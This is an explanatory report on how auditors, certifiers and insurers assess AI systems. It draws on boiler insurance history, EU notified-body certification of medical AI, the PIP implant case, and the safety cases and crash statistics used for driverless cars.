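# Verifiers and insurers between AI developers and regulators, and the evidence they need

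## What verifiers and insurers do between AI developers and regulators

Regulators write rules for AI systems but rarely inspect the systems. Much of that work falls to intermediaries, which are neither developers nor regulators and whose judgement of a system other people rely on. Some are verifiers (certifiers, auditors, testing laboratories and evaluation groups), who examine a system or a company and report whether it meets a requirement. Others are insurers, who decide whether to cover the losses a system may cause, and at what price. Verification and insurance are both much older than AI, and one nineteenth-century company did both.

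### The boiler insurer

In the 1850s, American steam boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to the company history of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB). The founders, who set up the company in Connecticut in 1866, argued that inspection would make boilers safer and that insurance would give owners a reason to let inspectors in. Insurance would also be a reason to trust the inspections, since the company would pay if its inspector missed something.

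Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reproduces the Hartford company's report for February 1869. Inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. They condemned four boilers as beyond repair. One inspector tested a corroded plate with his hammer and knocked a hole through it. State and city laws at the time required only a hydraulic test, which puts the boiler under water pressure, so a boiler could satisfy the law while scale and corrosion built up inside. Hartford insured a boiler only once it was in good repair. These are the company's own figures, and it had a service to sell, but it is easy to believe that boilers with badly worn plates could pass the legal test.

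Boiler inspection and boiler insurance began separately in England. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes a Manchester association that sent inspectors to its members' boilers from 1855. It only gave advice, and it lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected burst. Some steam users didn't join for that reason, and from 1859 rival companies offered inspection with an insurance policy attached. The association objected that insurance would "induce a carelessness" among owners. By 1864 it had lost so much business that it accepted liability for inspected boilers too.

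That history shows two ways an intermediary can influence safety. A verifier issues a judgement that others rely on. If the judgement is wrong, the verifier may lose its reputation, but somebody else usually bears the damage. An insurer risks its own money, though the sum has to be large enough to matter. Bartrip notes that many British owners bought a nominal policy of perhaps £100 just to get a cheap inspection, and that insurers with so little at risk sometimes did not bother to inspect.

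### Verification, validation, certification, accreditation

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. Four of its terms are used in every field where intermediaries work.

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that it does what its real use needs. ISO/IEC distinguish the two partly by time. Verification confirms claims about results already obtained, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A chatbot that passed every test in its specification would pass verification, but it would fail validation if it were unfit for the frightened or confused people who will use it.

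Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. Governments can also choose the assessors directly. European Union states designate private certifiers, called notified bodies, to assess products under EU law. Some American proposals would have a government license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check AI models or their developers.

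The ISO/IEC definitions classify assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own system. An outside consultant who acts on the developer's behalf and under its control is also doing first-party work. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the system, as a hospital does when it tests software before buying it. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Insurers don't fit neatly into these categories, because they are independent of the developer but examine the system for their own purposes.

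ISO/IEC caution that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but does not by itself create a contractual or legal guarantee, a point that buyers of certified products tend to overlook. The statement can also stop being true, so the issuing body has to repeat its checks (called "surveillance" in the standard) and can suspend or withdraw the statement if the product no longer conforms.

### The chain from rule to reliance

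Most of the arrangements now forming around AI follow the same sequence, though the parties and the names change.

1. Someone sets a requirement. This may be a legislature, a standards body, or a customer writing a contract. Without a stated requirement an examiner has nothing to examine against.
2. The developer assembles evidence that its system meets the requirement, usually test results and documents to begin with.
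3. The intermediary examines that evidence and, if it has the access, gathers more by running its own tests, reading internal records or interviewing staff.
4. The verifier issues a certificate or a report, or refuses. The insurer issues a policy, perhaps with conditions, or declines the risk.
5. A regulator, a customer or a court relies on the result. A regulator may let a certified product onto the market. A court may treat an audit as evidence that a company took reasonable care.

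Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite this last use as one benefit of auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes regular third-party audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The law has not yet settled how much care a business must take when it deploys such a model. An audit done beforehand gives the business evidence to present if a court later considers whether it was negligent.

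Auditing and insurance can also support each other. An insurer can use an audit report instead of starting its own examination from scratch, and it can offer better terms to customers who build on audited models. It is less clear whether insurers can create the demand for audits. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that, in the short term, insurers need better auditing before they can do much to promote it. It also predicts that insurance will deal mainly with legal liability, which leaves out harms for which nobody can sue.

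### How an insurer sets a price

In underwriting, an insurer assesses a risk and decides whether to cover it, at what price and with what limits. To set the price, or premium, the insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its likely size. For example, a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $500,000 loss gives an expected loss of $5,000 a year. The insurer then adds the cost of inspections and of selling and administering the policy, plus a margin because the estimate may be wrong and a bad year can bring many claims at once.

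Boiler insurers did this with little data at first. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the fiftieth anniversary of the American business, reports that Hartford's founders settled on 1 to 1.5 per cent of the sum insured, largely by judgement. By Fitch's time the method was more explicit. For a plant with N boilers and M thousand dollars of cover, he gives

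premium = 25N + L + 2M + 0.10NM

in dollars. The term 25N pays for inspection and overheads, and L adjusts for districts where inspectors have to travel further. The rest pays for losses: two dollars per thousand of cover, plus ten cents per thousand for each boiler, which goes partly towards catastrophes. Three boilers with $50,000 of cover would cost $190 before the district adjustment, of which $75 is inspection and overheads. Across the business as a whole, inspection took about half of all premium income. Fitch thought this money well spent, since a manufacturer gains more from an explosion prevented than from one reimbursed, and he warned that skimping on inspection risked a disproportionate rise in losses.

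AI is harder to price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains why for AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions with little or no human supervision. The length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so by the time an insurer has enough claims to calculate from, those claims come from systems that customers have already replaced. The paper, several of whose authors work for insurers, suggests using performance test scores in place of loss history. That seems reasonable, though a score helps with pricing only if the test resembles the work the agent will do.

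The margin an insurer adds to expected claims, to allow for many losses at once, is also a problem. Boilers in different towns failed separately, although Fitch could cite thirty-six that exploded together at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of AI deployments, by the count Trout and colleagues cite. One defect in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week. If the margin plus expected claims exceeds what customers will pay, they and the insurer cannot agree on a price.

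Another difficulty is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. This was the Manchester association's complaint, and it applies easily to AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives the examples of a business that assigns its agent higher-stakes tasks once insured, and a model provider that spends less on safety because a policy will cover the damage. Insurers can respond by leaving the customer to pay the first part of each loss (a deductible), charging careless customers more, monitoring what customers do, making cover conditional on particular precautions, or refusing a claim when the customer broke the terms.

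People have long disagreed about whether these tools are enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives examples of insurers that enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research, and of insurers that underpriced risks to win market share or steered customers towards box-checking. Trout argues that insurance reduces overall harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages.

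Adverse selection occurs when mainly the riskiest customers buy insurance. Suppose ten firms run AI agents. Five careful firms have expected losses of $2,000 a year each, five careless ones have expected losses of $10,000 each, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. It must charge every firm at least the average, $6,000. The careful firms have little reason to pay three times their expected loss, and if they leave, the insurer collects $6,000 from each remaining customer but can expect to pay out $10,000. Raising the price does not bring the careful firms back. Evidence that lets the insurer tell the two groups apart helps, so the insurer has a commercial reason to inspect firms even where no law requires it.

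### The evidence

Hartford's hammer test found what the hydraulic test missed because the two tests detect different things. Different kinds of evidence about AI systems also reveal different things, and six kinds recur.

| Evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Test results | How does the system perform on cases that someone chose in advance? |
| Development documents | What did the developer build, from what data, and which risks did it consider? |
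| Operating logs | What did the system do on a particular occasion, and which version was running? |
| Explanations of outputs | Which parts of the input led to this particular output? |
| Field and claims data | How often does the system fail in real use, and what do the failures cost? |
| Incident reports | What went wrong in one event, or nearly went wrong, and why? |

Certifiers and underwriters usually have to decide before anyone uses the system, when tests and development documents are already available. But the developer often produces both. Logs provide traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an output came about, but only if someone decided to keep them before the accident. Explanations have no real counterpart in the boiler trade. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) counts verification bodies among the groups that need explanations. A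 common technique is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to one output.

Claims data are the most relevant evidence for an insurer, but they arrive last. Each insurer also sees only its own customers' losses. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to pool incident data, and to encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim.

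### Why use intermediaries, and the standing worries

Governments could do all this checking themselves, and some already do part of it. British and American government institutes, for example, have tested models before release. The usual arguments for private intermediaries are expertise, speed and cost. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, or to adapt as quickly as the technology changes. One audit can also serve many customers who would otherwise each have to investigate the same model. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* adds that outside assurers can be impartial about a developer, which the developer cannot be about itself. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that carry out such assessments, want private auditors, with a public authority supervising their competence and independence.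 Partnership on AI does not propose excluding the state either.

Outside auditing has long raised concerns about conflicts of interest and access. The company being examined commonly pays the examiner and may choose another next time. The best-known failures, including Enron and Wirecard, come from financial auditing. Even an honest and skilled auditor can have too little access. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models could only send inputs and read outputs, and could not see the model's internals or the company's records.

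Checks can also be shallow. An auditor can tick off documents without asking whether the system is safe, or examine a model once and leave the certificate standing after the developer has changed it. Insurers can similarly sell cover without inspecting the AI. In March 2026 HSB, now part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced liability insurance for small businesses that use AI. One of its examples is a shop whose chatbot writes faulty instructions for installing a dishwasher, causing a flood in a customer's home. The announcement describes the claims the policy may pay but doesn't mention any inspection of the insured business's AI. For a small policy sold as an addition to a business's existing cover, an inspection might well cost more than the insurer expects to lose, which was also the problem with the £100 boiler policies.

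## Medical AI and the European notified bodies

In the European Union, a manufacturer cannot sell a medical device above the lowest risk class until a notified body has certified it. The manufacturer picks and pays the notified body, but a national authority decides whether the body is fit to do the work. Unlike the Manchester boiler association, a notified body can keep a product off the market.

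ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is a good device to follow through the process because no doctor checks part of its work. When the software analyses a chest X-ray and finds with confidence that nothing needs action, it writes the final report without a radiologist seeing the image. This could automate 15 to 40 per cent of a department's daily reporting, according to MedImaging's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest x-rays without radiologist involvement*. Oxipit announced ChestLink's certificate in March 2022 (DOTmed, *Oxipit awarded CE mark for first autonomous AI medical imaging application*, 2022). Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, bought Oxipit in April 2026.

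### From risk class to certificate

The process starts with assigning the device to one of the four risk classes the European Commission describes: I (low), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) and III (high). Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, diagnostic software is normally in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. ChestLink is in class IIb. One could argue for class III because a missed lung cancer can kill, but the class depends a good deal on how the manufacturer words the intended purpose.

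The notified body then audits the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing and testing the product, controlling risks, choosing suppliers and handling complaints. Auditors visit the company and check whether staff follow the procedures, which they can do without running the software on any X-rays.

Reviewers also read the technical documentation, in which the manufacturer describes the device, its purpose, its risks and its test results. They read this file for every class III device, but for class IIb software the MDR lets them read it only for a representative device from each group of similar products. A large manufacturer may therefore have certified products whose files no outsider has read closely, though sampling makes little difference for a company with a small range.

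In the file's clinical evaluation, the manufacturer has to show that the device's benefits to patients outweigh its risks in real use. MedImaging reports that before certification, ChestLink ran for more than a year at several pilot sites under radiologists' supervision and processed over 500,000 X-rays. Oxipit reported 99 per cent sensitivity (the share of abnormal images that the software flags as abnormal) and no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*.

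That is a strong result, but a reviewer also needs to know how many of the pilot images were abnormal, who decided that they were, and what the company counted as clinically relevant. The number of abnormal images affects how often ChestLink's unsupervised reports are wrong. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 of them abnormal, and ChestLink clears 200 without a radiologist. At 99 per cent sensitivity, it would clear five abnormal images, so one in 40 of its unsupervised reports would be wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 images were abnormal and ChestLink still cleared 200, one in 200 would be wrong.

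If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate for up to five years, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product. Auditors return at least once a year. Between visits the manufacturer collects complaints and performance data and must report serious incidents to the authorities. ChestLink gives hospitals daily summaries of the reports it has written alone. A hospital could use these to notice, for example, that the software had begun to clear far more images after a change of scanner. But to find a missed tumour, somebody has to reread a sample of the cleared images or follow up the patients.

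The manufacturer must also go back to the notified body before making a significant change, such as widening the device's intended purpose. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveyed every notified body for the Commission, counted 32,898 applications under the MDR up to the end of February 2026, of which 9,724 were for changes to existing certificates. AI developers often retrain their models, so they may need such approvals more often than ventilator makers do.

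Devices built on language models take the same route. In April 2025 VDE (2025), a German technical association that had worked with the manufacturer, announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed, a chatbot for doctors, in class IIb. According to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, the system searches a database of validated medical sources and gives references with its answers. It was arguably harder to review than software that reads chest X-rays, because doctors can phrase a question in countless ways and any fixed test covers only a few of them, whereas chest X-rays resemble one another.

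### What the AI Act adds

ChestLink and Prof. Valmed both reached the market under the device rules alone. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will add duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that already need a notified body. In March 2026 the MDR was still the only route to market for these devices, according to *AI Act AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) by DQS, a certification company. The new duties were due to start on 2 August 2027 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028.

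Article 43 of the AI Act sets out the assessment routes. Developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, can assess their own systems. Medical devices go through the MDR procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. Device manufacturers had wanted to deal only with the MDR. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the European Parliament backed a version of this idea, but the final compromise left it out. Machinery makers did get such an arrangement.

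The European Commission's *Article 11* lets the manufacturer compile a single set of technical documentation for both laws. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain, including the system's intended purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier versions, and the other hardware and software with which it interacts. The documentation must also describe where the training data came from and how people labelled them, and include signed and dated test reports. The labels matter a great deal for software that reads X-rays. If a single radiologist labelled the images, the software may have learned that person's mistakes, and a test that uses the same labels will count those mistakes as correct.

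Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the images that produced a match, so the manufacturer of a medical device has to work out which events are relevant. For ChestLink, a useful log would identify the image and the software version, and record the confidence score and whether the system issued the report or passed the image to a radiologist. An investigator could then reconstruct how the software came to report a particular image as normal when it showed a tumour.

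Such a log can still leave out the cause of an accident. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from the way people and software divide the work, which logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not capture. For example, an emergency doctor might send a patient home, wrongly believing that a radiologist had read the X-ray. The log would show a normal report from ChestLink but not the misunderstanding.

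The European Commission's *Article 13* requires that hospitals receive enough information to interpret a system's output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, the conditions that may reduce it and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe the system's technical means of explaining an output, but only "where applicable". This does not appear to oblige a manufacturer to build an explanation feature, such as a heat map over the suspicious part of a lung. How reliable such features are is a separate question. A radiology department deciding whether to let ChestLink report alone would probably learn more from ChestLink's error rate in similar patients than from an explanation feature.

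A manufacturer that puts a model on the market before 2 August 2028 can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Oxipit could therefore keep selling today's ChestLink under the MDR alone. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include devices for some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason not to improve ageing models, because redesigning a model to make it more accurate may trigger a full assessment under the AI Act.

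Existing notified bodies will do most of this work at first. At the end of February 2026, 52 were designated under the device laws for medical devices and 19 for diagnostic tests such as blood tests, including 18 designated for both. The 2026 amendments let these bodies assess AI devices too, provided that their authority has already checked their independence and competence against certain requirements of the AI Act. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The authority will then specify which technologies each body may assess, with one code for image and video systems and another for generative AI. A body with the expertise to certify ChestLink may therefore not be authorised to certify Prof. Valmed.

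### Documents, data and the model

Documents alone may show an assessor that the manufacturer tested the software on few children or on images from only one make of scanner, or that the software's stated purpose is wider than its tests. But the assessor needs the data themselves, not just a table of results, to check whether the same patients were in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the score. To learn how the software performs at a hospital that had no part in its development, somebody has to run it on that hospital's images.

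The European Commission's *Annex VII* grants notified bodies access in roughly the order below, and Article 43 applies the relevant parts to medical devices. The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant and only as far as its task requires. It can ask the manufacturer for more evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the manufacturer's tests do not satisfy it. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed, and it must give reasons for the request. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the manufacturer must retrain the system before applying again.

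Turning to the parameters only as a last resort seems sensible for a model that reads X-rays. An assessor would learn more about its error rate from a few thousand new images with reliable diagnoses than from its millions of parameters. Such images are hard to get because they have to come from patients whose data the manufacturer has never used, and someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for each. Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, discusses its members' need for manufacturers' data and for independent test data in its 2025 paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act*.

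### The PIP breast implants

A review of documents works only if the manufacturer sells the product that the documents describe. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The scandal affected some 300,000 women in 65 countries, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*.

Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) explains that PIP had appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body to audit its quality system. TÜV announced its visits in advance and did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records. The French authorities, not TÜV, established in 2010 that PIP was using the wrong silicone. TÜV argued in its defence that PIP had deceived its inspectors with false documents.

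Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV because PIP was insolvent. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP was not using the approved silicone. According to CMS's *PIP case ECJ clarifies scope of notified body's responsibilities under MDD 93/42*, a court in Frankenthal dismissed the claim in 2013 and an appeal court agreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU Court of Justice what the law at the time required of a notified body.

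In February 2017, the EU court ruled in case C-219/15 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But a notified body had to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). The court also held that the notified body's role exists to protect patients. But it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from the notified body (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

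French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In January 2017, DW reports, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay 20,000 plaintiffs €3,000 each, or €60 million in all. In a separate set of claims, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had cleared TÜV in 2015. France's Court of Cassation set that judgment aside in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021. A certifier's liability for the same audits can thus depend on where the victim sues, which makes it a weaker deterrent than Hartford's boiler policies were. *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* (Van Leeuwen, 2017) uses the PIP cases to show how hard it is to connect approval before sale with liability afterwards. The manufacturer's own liability to patients is separate, and is worth little to them if the manufacturer has no money.

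The EU's main response was the MDR. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product or check its production. For class III devices such as breast implants, they also check the essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities bought with the number of finished devices. That comparison would very likely have exposed PIP. According to the European Commission, manufacturers must now also supply stronger clinical evidence.

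Part of the PIP problem is easier to solve for software, because an auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the program running in a hospital with that of the version the notified body assessed. False or selective test results are harder to detect, and the AI Act leaves much of this to the assessor's judgement. The notified body "may" run additional tests during surveillance audits. Before certification, it must run its own tests only if it finds the manufacturer's unsatisfactory. An assessor fooled by a convincing file would have no reason to find them unsatisfactory, and TÜV said it was in a similar position.

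### Waiting times, cost and capacity

Critics of the MDR say that its stricter checks keep useful devices from patients, and certification does take a long time. In the Austrian institute's survey, 62 per cent of notified bodies that had issued quality-system certificates, which class IIb software normally needs, took 13 to 18 months to issue a new one. Another 30 per cent took 6 to 12 months. Where a device also needed a product certificate, 31 per cent of bodies took 19 to 24 months. These periods begin when the two sides sign a contract, which in about a third of cases happens more than two months after the application. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) also gives 13 to 18 months as the most common wait. The figures cover everything from implants to software, so certification may be faster or slower for AI devices.

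The Commission has accepted part of the criticism, concluding that limited capacity at notified bodies, together with unprepared manufacturers, could cause shortages and drive critical devices off the market. The EU therefore gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on a device's risk class, to move older devices to the new rules.

Notified bodies reply that they spend much of the time waiting for manufacturers. An earlier round of the same survey found that 58 per cent of the process time lay with the manufacturer and 42 per cent with the notified body, as IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports. In February 2026 only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. These are the notified bodies' own estimates, and they have an interest in blaming the applicants. Still, the reasons they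 gave for refusing applications point the same way. They cited incomplete applications 131 times and their own lack of resources 30 times. (One of the less common reasons was that the device lay "outside the scope of insurance", presumably the notified body's own liability cover.)

The cost of certification is harder to find out. In its *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, the consultancy I3CGlobal expects a 2026 regulation on notified bodies' procedures to make prices and timetables clearer. It advises manufacturers to start planning for renewal 12 to 18 months before a certificate expires. Certificates last at most five years, so a small company can spend a good part of each cycle preparing for the next one.

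On this evidence, certification delays devices, often by more than a year, but hiring more assessors would remove only some of the delay. Some of the waiting time is also useful. ChestLink's supervised pilots, for example, produced much of the evidence for letting it work alone, while radiologists were there to catch its mistakes.

Notified bodies could still run short of reviewers for AI. In October 2025 Team-NB warned that such a shortage could "massively hinder" the AI Act, Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup*. Yet by the end of that year notified bodies had 8 per cent fewer employees in conformity assessment and 21 per cent fewer subcontractors. According to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*, they had laid people off because manufacturers were submitting less work, and a new assessor takes 12 to 18 months to train.

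The timetable is tight for manufacturers too. Certification usually takes 13 to 18 months, so a company that wants to launch a new AI device in August 2028 would have to sign with a notified body between February and July 2027. The Commission's guidelines on applying the AI Act together with the device rules are not due until 1 August 2027.

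## Driverless cars: safety cases, crash records and insurance claims

Roads vary much more than chest X-rays do, and no list of tests can cover everything a driverless car will eventually meet, such as a mattress on the freeway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Regulators therefore increasingly ask the manufacturer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. (Some developers of frontier AI models now write safety cases too.) Once the cars are on the road, crash records and insurance claims help show whether the argument was right.

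### A safety case for one hazard

A driverless car might enter a freeway lane that a road crew has closed. The safety case for this hazard starts with the claim that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk to road crews on the freeways where it operates. Nobody can check that claim directly, so the manufacturer splits it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor might ask |
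|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a closure early enough to avoid it | Rates of missed closures and false alarms in recorded drives | Do the recordings include night, rain and cones that someone has knocked over? |
| It then changes lane or stops safely | Simulations and track tests | Does the simulated traffic behave like real drivers? |
| If it enters the closure anyway, it stops before it reaches anyone | Track tests with dummies | Could whatever hid the cones also hide a worker? |
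| The company notices failures and corrects them | Fleet logs, complaints from road crews, records of past corrections | Did the earlier corrections work? |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these pieces to the main claim, and part of it is arithmetic. Suppose the fleet passes 10,000 closures a year and fails to recognise one in 1,000, and so enters ten. Assume, pessimistically, that a worker is always in the way and that the car fails to stop in one of every 100 entries. The fleet would then hit a worker about once in ten years.

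That multiplication is valid only if the second failure is no more likely after the first. Low sun could prevent the cameras from detecting both the cones and the worker. If the car failed to stop in half of the closures it entered, the fleet would hit five workers a year, even if the rate of missed closures stayed the same. An assessor who only confirmed that each test report existed would miss this link between the failures.

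### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 is a voluntary American safety standard for autonomous products. It lists claims that a safety case should cover and leaves the manufacturer some freedom over how to support them. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a manufacturer claiming that its car perceives its surroundings well enough must report at least the rates of false negatives, such as missing a traffic cone, and false positives, such as detecting a cone that isn't there. A false positive could make the car brake hard in fast traffic.

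UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety, according to *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024). The standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk, and the safety case defines what is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that this gives latitude to whoever writes the safety case. The standard supplies long lists of prompts about unusual conditions, so an independent assessor can object when the manufacturer has overlooked one. The assessor will find it harder to object to a complete, well-argued case that sets the acceptable risk too high.

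Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest American robotaxi service, takes "absence of unreasonable risk" as its main claim in *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023). In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. (TÜV SÜD is a different company from TÜV Rheinland, which audited PIP.) The auditors read Waymo's policies on how staff write claims and choose evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. They concluded that the programme met an industry guide and an international standard for safety cases. They also spent several days on site for a separate audit of the staff who advise cars remotely. This kind of audit resembles a notified body's audit of a quality management system. It is useful evidence that Waymo builds its arguments carefully, but Waymo's announcement doesn't report any verdict from TÜV SÜD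 on whether the cars are safe enough.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving requires a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an American law firm's commentary on the draft, notes that the draft attaches no number to this standard. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need a safety management system that auditors have examined, evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk, continuous monitoring after launch, and a recorder for safety-relevant data.

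The safety case goes to a government's type-approval authority, which decides whether a vehicle model may go on sale. In some countries it goes to a designated assessor instead. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulators audit the manufacturer's analysis of driving scenarios to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Sidley adds that regulators also judge whether the simulations are realistic enough to rely on, and that they may demand demonstrations or further tests.

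The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on 24 June, and the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The regulation could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Blocking it would take objections from more than a fifth of the parties, or 13 countries if all 62 parties count. That many objections looks unlikely, because CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and agreed unanimously.

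Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer that obtains approval in one country can sell the car in the others without further checks. This avoids duplicated work, but one lenient authority could admit a car to all of them. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide whether to adopt them. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" write the text into its regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and as of May 2026 there was no federal standard for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech.

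The EU already approves driverless vehicles, but at first it limited each type to 1,500 registrations per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) lifted this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The rules for this narrow task are much more concrete than the UN regulation. In one test, examiners place an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and at the foot of a ramp, and the car must stop each time. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect. A car could stop every time for an object the size of a ten-year-old and still fail to detect a toddler, so the authority has to question the specification as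 well as watch the test.

### How many miles are enough?

Tests before launch say little about how often a car will kill someone, because human drivers rarely kill anyone either. The obvious alternative is to count miles. Suppose fatal events happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

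e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If no events occur in n miles, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate per mile is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, put the American road death rate in 2024 at about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death (3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100 million)) to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. If the human rate fell to 1.0, the fleet would need 300 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take more than eleven years to cover 250 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, gave a similar figure of 275 million miles.

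A single death raises the constant from 3 to about 4.7 and the required distance to roughly 395 million miles. Someone also has to decide which deaths count. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The human death rate includes every road death, whoever caused it, so a strict comparison would include this one too.

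The comparison is also weak because the national average covers rural highways, drunk drivers and old cars, while robotaxis mostly work in cities. The developer also changes the software long before the fleet has driven 250 million miles. A cautious assessor could restart the count with each version, but then no version would reach that total. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a Bayesian method for applying earlier evidence to changed conditions, using deliberately cautious assumptions. In practice, fleets and insurers mostly study events that are more common than deaths.

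### Insurance claims and crash counts

Swiss Re, a reinsurer, and Waymo compared driverless cars with human drivers using liability claims, in which people seek compensation for injuries or property damage they say the car caused. Their first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found no bodily injury claims, compared with 1.11 per million miles for human drivers. By the rule of three, the upper bound on Waymo's rate was 3 ÷ 3.8, or about 0.79 per million miles, which is below the human rate. The same mileage would have been almost useless for comparing death rates, because deaths are much rarer than injury claims.

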